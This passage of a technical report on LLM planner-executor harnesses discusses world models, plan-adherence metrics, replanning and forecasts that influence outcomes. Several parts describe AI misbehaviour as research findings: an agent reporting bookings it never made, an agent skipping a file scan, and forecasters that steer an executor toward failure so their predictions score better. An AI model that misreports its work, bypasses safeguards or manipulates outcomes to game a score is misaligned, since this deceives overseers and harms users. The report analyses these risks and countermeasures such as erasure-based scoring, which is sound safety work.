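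The Qwen team then trained another agent on everyday digital work simulated by the model, which raised that agent's score on one benchmark from 65.4 to 69.7. Qwen3.6-Plus scored only 50.8 for prediction, and with it as the simulator, the agent reached 66.7. This suggests that better predictions make better training environments, although two simulators are too few to establish a pattern.

In another experiment, the effect of practicing in a simulator depended on the simulator's instructions. An agent's initial success rate on Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, was 32.4%. It fell to 31.5% with ordinary simulation, but rose to 36.1% when the instructions described the hidden state of the environment and specified problems for the agent to handle, such as tool errors and incomplete results. The simulator's underlying ability was the same in both cases, so the gain came from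 the extra information and the more demanding practice.

The team also trained an agent to predict the environment itself. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The share of explicit predictions in its reasoning that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the trained agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown address before the server checked where to send the message. The agent therefore added the address to the list of known recipients. The original agent kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time.

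*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better predictions caused the better results. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict how a simulated household would respond to actions. Some versions learned from the correct responses, others from real responses to different actions, and others received random rewards.

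| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved on one try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| Correct responses | 57% | 37% |
| Mismatched responses | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

The model trained on mismatched responses kept about 89% of the improvement, even though its predictions were worse than before training. All the trained versions considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less often. When Che and colleagues removed the list of allowed actions, the version trained on correct responses solved 9% of tasks, compared with 14% to 15% for the mismatched and random versions. The Qwen team's before-and-after comparison has no such control, so some of its gains could come from similar changes in behaviour. Its models are much larger, though, and in at least one case, the mail-server example, a correct prediction led to the right action.

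Using a world model during a run doesn't reliably help. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), agents using the most accurate existing prediction method succeeded less often than agents with no world model in each of four comparisons, for example 42% of the time against 49%.

Lu and colleagues' predictive-path method did much better, but their experiments measured task success rather than prediction accuracy. With Gemma-4-26B, the method raised success from an ordinary agent's 20.1% to 65.7% on household tasks, and from 31.1% to 46.7% on science tasks. Results varied by model, and with Qwen3.5-9B the method did slightly worse than the ordinary agent on science tasks (32.2% against 34.4%).

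Comparing candidates explains only a small part of these gains. Gemma solved 60.4% of the 134 household tasks when it considered one action at a time, seven fewer tasks than when it compared eight. It still predicted that one action's result, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without a world model. Without the method's memory of lessons from earlier tasks, success was 56.7%. The predicted costs did matter with eight candidates. Raising $\lambda$ to 50, which makes the weights more equal, reduced success to 53.7%.

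The method took 6.7 seconds per step, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary agent. Extra attempts wouldn't have closed the gap on the household tasks, since the ordinary agent solved only 24.6% of them at least once in five tries. The team should test three versions on its own executor with the same time and budget: the full loop, one that considers a single candidate, and one that makes no predictions.

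### Keeping simulated results separate

A simulated test result looks like a real one. If the world model predicts "214 tests passed" and the harness adds that line to the executor's history, the executor may later act as if it had run the tests, and could stop work on a bug it never fixed.

Qian and colleagues' description of their own method shows how easily this can happen. After a simulation, their equation for the agent's trajectory adds the action and the predicted state:

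$$T_{t+1} = T_t \cup \{(a_t, S_{\text{pred}})\}$$

After a real action, it adds the action and the real state:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t \cup \{(a_t, S_{t+1})\}$$

The stored pair does not show whether the result came from the simulator or the real environment. The full algorithm also stores a label, $c_t$, that records this, but a harness built from the equations alone would lose that information.

The damage can outlast a single run if the system learns from its history. The Qwen team warns that an agent trained on a simulated search engine may later treat the engine's plausible but invented facts as true. The team therefore trained its search agent in openly fictional worlds, whose facts the agent couldn't confuse with real ones. Lu and colleagues update their agent's memory only after real actions, which keeps simulated results out of its lessons for later tasks. Records that mix simulated and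 real results also make it easier for a model to treat its own guesses as evidence, and for an attacker to plant false results through the world model.

In the bug queue, the harness should keep simulations in a separate log, recording the world model's version, the proposed action and the predicted response for each. If the executor takes that action, the harness can add the real response and score the prediction against it. The executor's history should contain only real observations and clearly labelled summaries of any simulations it needs for its next decision. Only real test runs should count towards the team's measure of success.

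Many coding actions don't need a world model because the harness can run them in a disposable copy of the repository, though it should still label the result as coming from a copy. A world model is more useful where copying is impossible or impractical, such as for a change to a customer's live database.

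## Checking whether the executor follows the plan

The planner's 80% forecast for the leap-year bug depends on its four-step plan: find the date parser, correct it, add a test and run the whole suite. To check whether the executor followed these steps, the harness has to measure plan adherence, the extent to which the trajectory contains them in the planned order.

### Comparing a trajectory with a plan

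Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, use a program to label each action in a coding trajectory with a phase of work. Opening a file counts as navigation and editing the application's code counts as patching. Writing a new test counts as reproducing the bug if it comes before the first edit, and as validation if it comes after. For a plan with $m$ phases, they then calculate

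$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{planned phases that appear}}{m}\qquad \text{order}=\frac{\text{most phases in the planned order}}{m}\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac{m}{m+\text{unplanned phases}}$$

For order, only the first appearance of each phase counts. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three.

Suppose the executor finds the parser, writes the leap-year test, corrects the parser and runs the suite. All four steps appear, so coverage is 1. The test came too early, but the other three steps are in the planned order, so order is 0.75. The executor did nothing unplanned, so fidelity is 1, and the overall score is

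$$(1\times 0.75\times 1)^{1/3}\approx 0.91$$

The table compares this with some other runs.

| What the executor does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes the test before the correction | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Never runs the suite | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Follows the plan, then writes a summary | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
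| Follows the plan, then edits the parser again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last run gets a perfect score even though no test ran on the final version of the code. A team that wants the test suite to run after the last edit has to check separately that it did.

A run that scores 0.91 can also be either good or bad. Many programmers would prefer to write the test first, so they can see it fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Liu and colleagues' example with this score is a failed run, in which the executor kept rewriting tests for the bug before it had looked at the relevant code.

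The labels seem reliable. Two people and the program labeled a sample of 320 actions and agreed with a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But each team needs its own list of phases. For example, Liu and colleagues treat running a project's existing tests as unplanned, while in the bug queue it is the last step of the plan.

### Plans the executor would have carried out anyway

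A high score doesn't show that the plan had any effect. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 trajectories from four models in the same harness, under eight plan settings. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The table shows how success on SWE-bench Verified changed under the other seven settings.

| Plan setting | Success compared with the standard plan |
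|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models, but only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| No reproduction phase | Lower for all four |
| No validation phase | Much lower for GPT-5 mini, slightly lower for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Slightly lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more so for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | About the same, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
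| Patch before reproduction | Moderately lower for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, about the same for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher across the models |

We can learn little about planning from DeepSeek-R1's results because it often wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, which usually ended the run early. It made these format errors on 349 of the 497 tasks without the reproduction phase and on 413 with the added summary.

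Without a plan, Devstral-small still went through all four standard phases in order in most runs, and GPT-5 mini often did everything except reproduce the bug. Much of their apparent adherence to the standard plan was therefore default behavior, presumably from training.

Suppose that, in the bug queue, the executor runs the whole suite in 45 of 50 runs with the plan and in 43 of 50 without it. A 90% forecast is about right in both cases. But the rate is only 4 points higher with the plan, with a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the plan may have had no effect. This matters if the planner later drops the suite from its plan to save time, because the executor will probably run it anyway. The comparison is fair only if the team assigns bugs to the two sets of runs at random.

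A plan can affect an executor that doesn't follow it closely. The two DeepSeek models often skipped or reordered the standard phases, yet their performance fell more than the other models' when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. Without it, they mostly went straight from navigation to a patch.

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's formatting errors explain part of that result, but GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted that step. An executor may treat a missing step as one it should skip. If the planner's steps for the leap-year bug don't mention the test suite, the executor could be less likely to run it than if it had no plan.

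A sensible plan can also hinder the executor. In 96 cases, counting each model separately, an executor failed to fix a bug with the plan but fixed it without, although only 31 of these held up when the researchers allowed for random variation. In the cases they read, the plan led the executor to write a test for the bug, but the test was wrong, and the executor kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model may sometimes have remembered the answer from training.

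Extra steps helped little, even when they were good practice. The long output from running the existing tests first seems to have shifted DeepSeek-V3's focus from the bug to setup problems. Reminders were the only change that consistently helped, but they raised adherence only for DeepSeek-V3, so better adherence can't fully explain the higher success rates.

### How often a whole plan survives

Liu and colleagues' phases are broad, and most bug fixes would include some of them by default. Oota and colleagues use a stricter test. The model writes a plan for the specific task, and every step must appear in the trajectory in the right order, though other actions may come in between. The table shows the range of pass rates for a general-purpose executor across three models.

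| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks. The full results start lower, at 12%, because the abstract's range leaves out Gemma 4's result on SWE-bench Verified. With WebArena included, they run from 12% to 68%. (For WebArena, the paper's text gives 66% to 69%, which doesn't match its own table.)

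Executors would follow longer plans in full less often even if they followed each step equally well, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An executor with an 80% chance of carrying out each step in order would follow a four-step plan in full 41% of the time and a seven-step plan 21% of the time. For Qwen3.6, the drop from 4–5-step plans to 6–7-step plans on Mind2Web and SWE-bench is about what a constant chance per step would produce. The drop is steeper on ALFWorld, where a constant chance would lead Qwen3.6 to follow about 23% of the 6–7-step plans in full, but it followed fewer than 10%.

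These percentages are rough. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 ALFWorld runs. The program agreed with them only modestly (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), and they agreed with each other about as poorly (0.35). Deciding whether a trajectory followed a free-form plan is evidently much harder than labelling single actions. The planner can make this judgement easier by wording its steps as precisely as its forecasts.

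### What enforcement changes

Oota and colleagues tested several designs for enforcing a plan in code. In the simplest, the executor carries out a plan without revising it. A hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals for separate workers, and a search executor tries several plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge choose the best run. The table gives success rates.

| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan shown | Fixed plan enforced | Best enforced design |
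|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44% | 48% | 56% | 92% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 54% | 54% | 55% | 80% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 11% | 15% | 52% | 60% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38% | 36% | 37% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 18% | 22% | 30% | 33% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 13% | 13% | 25% | 29% (hierarchical) |

Showing the executor a plan made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan helped Gemma a great deal but barely helped DeepSeek. On WebArena, DeepSeek did worse with an enforced fixed plan (37%) than with one it could ignore (47%). The largest gains came from designs that do much more than enforce a plan, such as the search executor, which tried more than three plans per task on average. Extra attempts don't explain all of its advantage, since DeepSeek reached only 53% on ALFWorld when it made three attempts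 without a plan and the same kind of judge chose between them.

Oota and colleagues didn't score the enforced runs for order, because the code guarantees it. A forecast of that order is certain to come true, so the planner deserves no credit for it. The forecast and the base rate both get a Brier score of 0, which leaves the skill score undefined. The team should keep such forecasts out of its averages. If it mixed 50 of them with 50 ordinary forecasts that had a Brier score of 0.25, the average would fall to 0.125 and the planner would look twice as good.

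The executor may not finish a plan even when the plan is enforced, so it is worth forecasting whether it will. Within a limit of 24 steps in the environment, the executor completed every step of the fixed plan in 54% to 73% of ALFWorld runs, 3% to 9% of Mind2Web runs and about 1% of SWE-bench runs. Runs with DeepSeek and an enforced fixed plan still repaired 37% of the SWE-bench bugs. If the measure of completion is right, nearly all of those repairs came from runs that didn't finish the plan.

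Instead of enforcing the plan, the planner can write it in a different format. Zambrano and colleagues wrote plans for their 158 hard web tasks as lists of subgoals, checklists of requirements, pseudocode and short narratives. When GPT-4.1-mini planned for itself, it solved as many tasks at least once with narratives as with subgoal lists. On the tasks it solved, it succeeded in 75% of runs with narratives and 42% with subgoal lists. As the executor, Qwen2.5-VL solved the most tasks with checklists, whichever model wrote them, while no format was consistently best for Gemini. With so few solved tasks, luck could explain some of these differences. The researchers also measured success rather than how closely the executor followed the plan, so a format might help because the executor follows it more closely or because the planner writes better plans in it.

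### Retry, replan or carry on

When the harness detects a deviation during a run, it has to decide how to respond. Daneshi and colleagues built a travel-booking system that makes this choice after every booking. A classical planner decides what to book, a language-model agent makes each booking, and a monitoring program compares the result with the plan.

Sometimes the agent books nothing. It may report a booking it never made, use up its limit of 1,000 tokens or fail to choose an option. Daneshi and colleagues call these Type I errors, and the system tries again.

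In a Type II error, the agent books something that doesn't fit the plan. For example, the agent may choose a different flight because the planned one is over budget. The system then keeps the new flight, updates the planner's description of the trip and plans the remaining bookings around it. If a booking causes a timing conflict, such as a taxi that reaches the hotel hours after the planned check-in, the system removes that booking, keeps the others and replans. Daneshi and colleagues offer this as a demonstration and report no success rates. The system can't yet handle cases where nothing fits the budget.

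The same distinction applies to the bug queue. If the executor writes a tool call in the wrong format, the harness can ask for it again. If the test suite can't start because a library is missing, the same attempt will fail again, so the planner has to add a step. But a retry is safe only if the first attempt had no lasting effect. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that uncertainty about whether a write to an outside system succeeded can rule out a retry. If a payment request times out, for instance, the payment may already have gone through.

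How much of the old plan to keep depends on how many steps relied on the broken one. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives the average number of steps that need checking when one of $n$ steps breaks at random:

$$1+\frac{R}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the number of pairs in which one step depends on another, directly or indirectly. In the bug queue, correcting the parser and adding a test both depend on finding the parser, and running the suite depends on all three earlier steps. There are five such pairs, so the average is $1+5/4$, or 2.25 steps. The average would be 1 if the four steps were independent and 2.5 if each depended on the one before.

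In Tewari's model, the best policy is to repair the plan when the damage is shallow, write a new one when it is deep, and give up when even a new plan isn't worth the effort. Changing a plan also causes disruption if other people or agents rely on it. Tewari cites a travel-planning benchmark in which full replanning changed six to nine items in an itinerary and repair changed one or two. No single strategy was best throughout the benchmark. It follows from the model that if replanning took no effort, the only reason to keep the old plan would be that others rely on it. In the bug queue, that would favour a new plan unless, say, a reviewer had already approved the old one.

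### How often to reconsider the plan

Tewari's conclusion depends on the new plan being the best one available. A language model's new plan may be worse than its old one, and replanning also takes time.

Researchers studied the time agents spend reconsidering their plans long before language models. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simulated grid in which an agent earned points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time planning. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that their plan had become pointless.

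Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found a similar trade-off with a language model, even though its game world paused while it planned. They had Llama 3.3 70B write a new plan at fixed intervals in two environments, a Minecraft-like game and a search through a partly hidden network. In both, the model did best at an intermediate interval. In the network search, planning before every action led to the most backtracking. The researchers suggest replanning only when

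$$\mathbb{E}[V(\text{new plan})]-V(\text{old plan}) > \text{cost of tokens, delay and instability}$$

where $V$ is the expected future reward. Instability is the harm from switching between inconsistent plans, which cheaper computing doesn't remove. Asking the model to plan only when necessary didn't work well, because it tended to plan either always or never.

*PilotRL* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Its agent did best in a simple grid world when it updated its plan at every step, and its success rate fell by about 15% when it updated every five steps. But the agent normally updated at every step, so the longer interval may have been unfamiliar to it.

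Zambrano and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared a fixed list of subgoals with a single agent that rewrote its list at every step. With Qwen2.5-VL, the fixed list solved 2.5% of tasks at least once and succeeded in 85% of runs on those tasks. Rewriting solved 5.1% of tasks at least once, but succeeded in only 55% of runs on them. Multiplying these figures gives overall success rates of 2.1% for the fixed list and 2.8% for rewriting. Gemini showed the same pattern, at 3.0% and 3.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini showed no difference. Fixed plans were more consistent on the tasks they could solve but didn't produce more successes overall.

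The harness can wait to replan until a forecast turns out wrong, instead of replanning on a schedule. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested this with an agent cooperating with a partner. The agent replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its predictions, which happened about twice per episode in one setting. Three other rules triggered between 43 and 169 replans, with similar rewards.

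The forecasts already in the bug queue's log could help decide when to replan. If the planner gave a 90% chance that the test suite would start and it doesn't, that is a good reason to reconsider the plan. But the harness should replan only if later steps depend on the predicted outcome, because some forecasts will fail by chance. With five independent 90% forecasts per run, at least one will fail in 41% of runs even if the planner is perfectly calibrated.

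### When a deviation is an improvement

A deviation can be an improvement when the executor acts on something the planner didn't know, such as the script that generates the date-parsing file. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that revised their plans after exploring a website. The share of steps that perfectly matched a human-written plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed more subgoals. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating adherence as a warning signal rather than something to maximise.

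An executor can deviate from the plan and reach the goal without improving on the plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent could use another scanner or upload the file unscanned. Both routes complete the upload, but the second loses the protection of the scan. An attacker may also have caused the deviation. PEAR, a robustness benchmark for planner-executor systems, examines this risk.

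Comparing the success rates of runs that followed the plan with those that didn't can mislead as well. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and include it on hard ones, which makes skipping look better than it is. Here is an invented example with 200 bugs:

| | Reproduced the bug | Skipped reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bugs | 19 of 20 fixed (95%) | 72 of 80 fixed (90%) |
| Hard bugs | 32 of 80 fixed (40%) | 6 of 20 fixed (30%) |
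| All bugs | 51 of 100 fixed (51%) | 78 of 100 fixed (78%) |

Skipping the reproduction step lowers the success rate for both easy and hard bugs, but when the two groups are combined, skipping it appears to raise the rate by 27 points. A fairer test is to run the executor on the same bugs in disposable copies of the repository, with the step required in some runs and optional in others.

For the bug queue, the team could let the executor depart from the plan while finding and fixing a fault, as long as it records why. The harness should run the whole test suite itself after the last edit, so that this check doesn't depend on whether the executor follows the plan.

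## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

If the executor reads the planner's 80% forecast for the leap-year bug, it may behave differently, and that can change the chance of success the planner was trying to estimate. Write $f(p)$ for the executor's chance of success when the planner announces $p$. If nobody reads or acts on the forecast, $f$ is the same for every $p$. Otherwise it can have almost any shape. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate after the announcement:

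$$p = f(p)$$

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts hospital models that have these two effects. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies, but a forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can lead to extra care that prevents the return.

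If a higher forecast makes success less likely, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still accurate once the executor has seen it. Suppose the executor works carefully and succeeds 90% of the time when told its chance is below 0.5, but otherwise gets careless and succeeds 30% of the time. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fixed point always exists if $f$, the success rate as a function of the forecast, is continuous. The example has none because its success rate jumps at 0.5.

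### Two accurate forecasts, one of them harmful

Now suppose the executor gives up easily and succeeds only 10% of the time if it is told its chance of success is below 0.5, but succeeds 80% of the time otherwise. The forecast then has two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.8. The costs below use the earlier prices of $5 for a run and $100 for a person to take over after a failure.

| Planner always announces | Bugs fixed | Calibration error | Expected Brier score | Cost per bug |
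|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | $95 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | $25 |

Both planners are perfectly calibrated, but the pessimistic one has the better Brier score because its forecast made the executor fail reliably, which made the outcome easier to predict. At a fixed point the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is lowest near 0 and 1. The pessimistic planner also has the better logarithmic score (0.33 against 0.50). Each planner only repeats its own base rate, so both have a skill score of 0 and the pessimistic one is not the better forecaster.

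The problem wouldn't show up in the log of past runs, because nine out of ten bugs did go unfixed, as predicted. King and Mertens (2023) observe in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a true prediction is hard to fault, and a series of them is even harder. Asking the planner to allow for its own influence doesn't help either, because the forecast of 0.1 already does. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* makes this point about public services, where forecasts that account for their own effect often lead to outcomes nobody wants.

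Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, meaning that each would be accurate if published. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so a forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive scores no better than one that leaves it likely to collapse.

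### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards that coincide when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Applied to a single forecast, $p$ is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that $p$ produced. Under a strictly proper score, only a fixed point is stable. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when each forecast is scored on the outcomes it would produce.

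The two can be as far apart as possible. Take an executor that responds gradually, with $f(p)=0.2+0.6p$. The only fixed point is 0.5. The expected Brier score works out as $0.2+0.2\,p(1-p)$:

| Announced | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0 or 1 is wrong by 20 points, but either one makes the executor's result more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. The score again doesn't distinguish the useful extreme from the harmful one.

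Refitting the planner to recent results leads to the stable forecast of 0.5. If the planner starts by announcing 0.8, the executor succeeds 68% of the time, so the refitted planner announces 0.68. The executor then succeeds 61% of the time, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 0.5. With the executor that gives up below 0.5, refitting ends at whichever fixed point is on the same side as the first announcement, so a planner that starts at 0.4 never gets data showing that 0.8 was possible. With the executor that gets careless, the forecast alternates between 0.9 and 0.3 forever.

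Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal forecasts lie close together. The distance between them depends on how strongly outcomes respond, and a slope of 0.6 is a strong response.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A stability check only needs the outcomes that one forecast produces, while an optimality check needs the outcomes that every possible forecast would produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). For the bug queue, a team can check stability with one batch of runs but needs the whole of $f$ to check optimality.

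### Why the best score goes to a wrong forecast

The gradual example might look like a special case. For the Brier score, a short calculation shows that it isn't. The expected score has the same two parts as before, but both now depend on the forecast:

$$B(p) = \big(p-f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big)$$

The first is the planner's error and the second is the noise in the outcome. At a fixed point the first part is zero, and it stays tiny for small departures because it grows with their square. The second part changes in direct proportion. Its slope at the fixed point is

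$$f'(p)\,(1-2p)$$

so unless this is zero, the planner can improve its score by moving slightly away from the truth.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of settings, a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of heads $f(p)=0.49+0.3p$. A forecast of 0.7 is the fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance of heads, and its expected squared error is 0.210. A forecast of 0.85 has the lowest expected squared error, 0.201, but the chance of heads is then 74.5%. If heads stood for the executor succeeding, a planner that minimised this error would overstate the executor's chances by more than 10 percentage points.

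Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the forecaster knows $f$ and picks the forecast with the best expected score, and that the score is strictly proper and twice differentiable. They also assume that $f$ is drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, and that no exact value or slope has a positive probability. Under these assumptions, there is zero probability that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast.

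The exceptions are the cases where the slope above is zero. This happens when $f$ is flat. The executor that gives up behaves the same way for any forecast below 0.5, so 0.1 was both the accurate forecast and the best-scoring one. For the Brier score, it also happens when the fixed point is exactly 0.5. Announcing 0.5 is then the best choice if the slope of $f$ there is below 0.5, and the worst if the slope is above 0.5, as in the table.

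For a forecast of success or failure under the Brier score, their bound on the error becomes

$$|p-f(p)| \le L\,\big|p-\tfrac12\big|$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$. The coin example reaches this limit exactly ($0.3\times0.35=0.105$). The bound is useful because it shows when a team can ignore the problem. If raising the announcement by 10 points never moves the success rate by more than 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most 5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and linear $f$. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is large enough to matter for a decision.

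A different scoring rule can only partly solve this. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. For three or more outcomes, such as "fixed", "not fixed" and "ran out of steps", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

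### Whether a trained planner would exploit this

These results describe a forecaster that deliberately picks the best-scoring announcement. A language model, however, learned to predict existing text, which its predictions could not change. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that such training gives a model no reason to take its own influence into account. But it gives no reason to ignore that influence either, since the training data has no cases where a prediction could have affected the outcome but didn't. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises.

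One concern is that a very capable model might search for forecasts that make themselves true. Such a model would tend to favour predictable worlds, which are not generally good ones. A dead person is easier to predict than a living one, and in the bug queue the most predictable executor is the one that gives up.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, are more hopeful about models trained on past data. Such a model may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to steer outcomes, because training never rewarded steering. If it later makes a forecast that influences the outcome, it can settle only on a fixed point. They consider this safer but not safe, because the model might still settle on a bad fixed point.

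The method of training on live results also matters. Suppose the planner announces $p$, the run ends with outcome $y$, and ordinary gradient descent moves the forecast towards $y$. This update ignores the effect of $p$ on $y$. On average it moves the forecast in the direction of $f(p)-p$ and stops when $f(p)=p$. In the gradual example, it would bring the planner to 0.5. Reinforcement learning with policy gradients instead tries various forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, which would drive the same planner towards 0 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search over training settings can bring back the same incentive if it keeps whichever setting earned the best total score. *Predictors as agents*, an online discussion, similarly distinguishes trying many random models and keeping the best, which would select for self-fulfilling forecasts, from gradient descent, which needn't.

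Hathidara used policy gradients to train shopping and household agents to state their confidence. If an agent can still read its earlier confidence while it works, this kind of reward could in principle favour forecasts that make failure certain. Hathidara also rewarded success, which changes the incentive. For the executor that gives up, announcing 0.1 would earn an average of $0.1+0.91=1.01$ and announcing 0.8 would earn $0.8+0.84=1.64$. But rewarding success also encourages exaggeration. With $f(p)=0.49+0.3p$, the combined reward is highest for an announcement of 100%, when the real chance of success is 79%.

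*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other routes to the same behaviour, including competition between models. A team can create this competition without training anything. If it tests a pessimistic planner prompt and an optimistic one, shows the executor their forecasts, and keeps the prompt with the lower Brier score, it will choose the planner that forecasts a 0.1 probability of success. This can happen without either planner intending to manipulate the executor. Whenever the executor can read the forecast, the team should therefore compare success rates as well as Brier scores.

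### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove the incentive. Their subject is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs: nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle earns nothing. Its reward is

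$$R = I_E\,S(y,p)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper score. The oracle gains only when its answer had no influence, so its best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast.

In the bug queue, the harness could hide the forecast in a random tenth of runs and score or train the planner only on those runs. It would have to hide the forecast from everyone who might act on it, and not use it to route bugs or set step limits. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. The same problem would arise if the harness retried a failed run from the hidden tenth with a new, visible forecast and counted the retry as part of the same result.

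The main cost is that the forecast describes a situation that usually doesn't occur. Suppose the executor that gives up below 0.5 fixes 60% of bugs when it sees no forecast. The planner correctly learns to say 0.6. Shown that number, the executor fixes 80%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of its undisturbed level plus 60% of the forecast. The error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on public ones didn't. For a company that would have earned 6, the network said 6 and the company earned 7.8. (The forecast that would have come true in public is 10.5.)

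The method also uses little of the data. With 100 bugs a month, hiding one forecast in ten gives the team only ten scored forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. The accuracy of the oracle's forecasts then depends on the accuracy of that model.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough for very capable predictors, because other AI systems might work out the hidden forecast and act on it. An executor that runs on the same model as the planner could similarly guess the forecast from the bug report. They also suggest asking only about the past, which a forecast can't change. A team can do this with little effort by having the planner forecast old runs whose results it hasn't seen. This tests how well the planner forecasts runs that its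 forecast doesn't affect, but not how an executor would react to reading the forecast.

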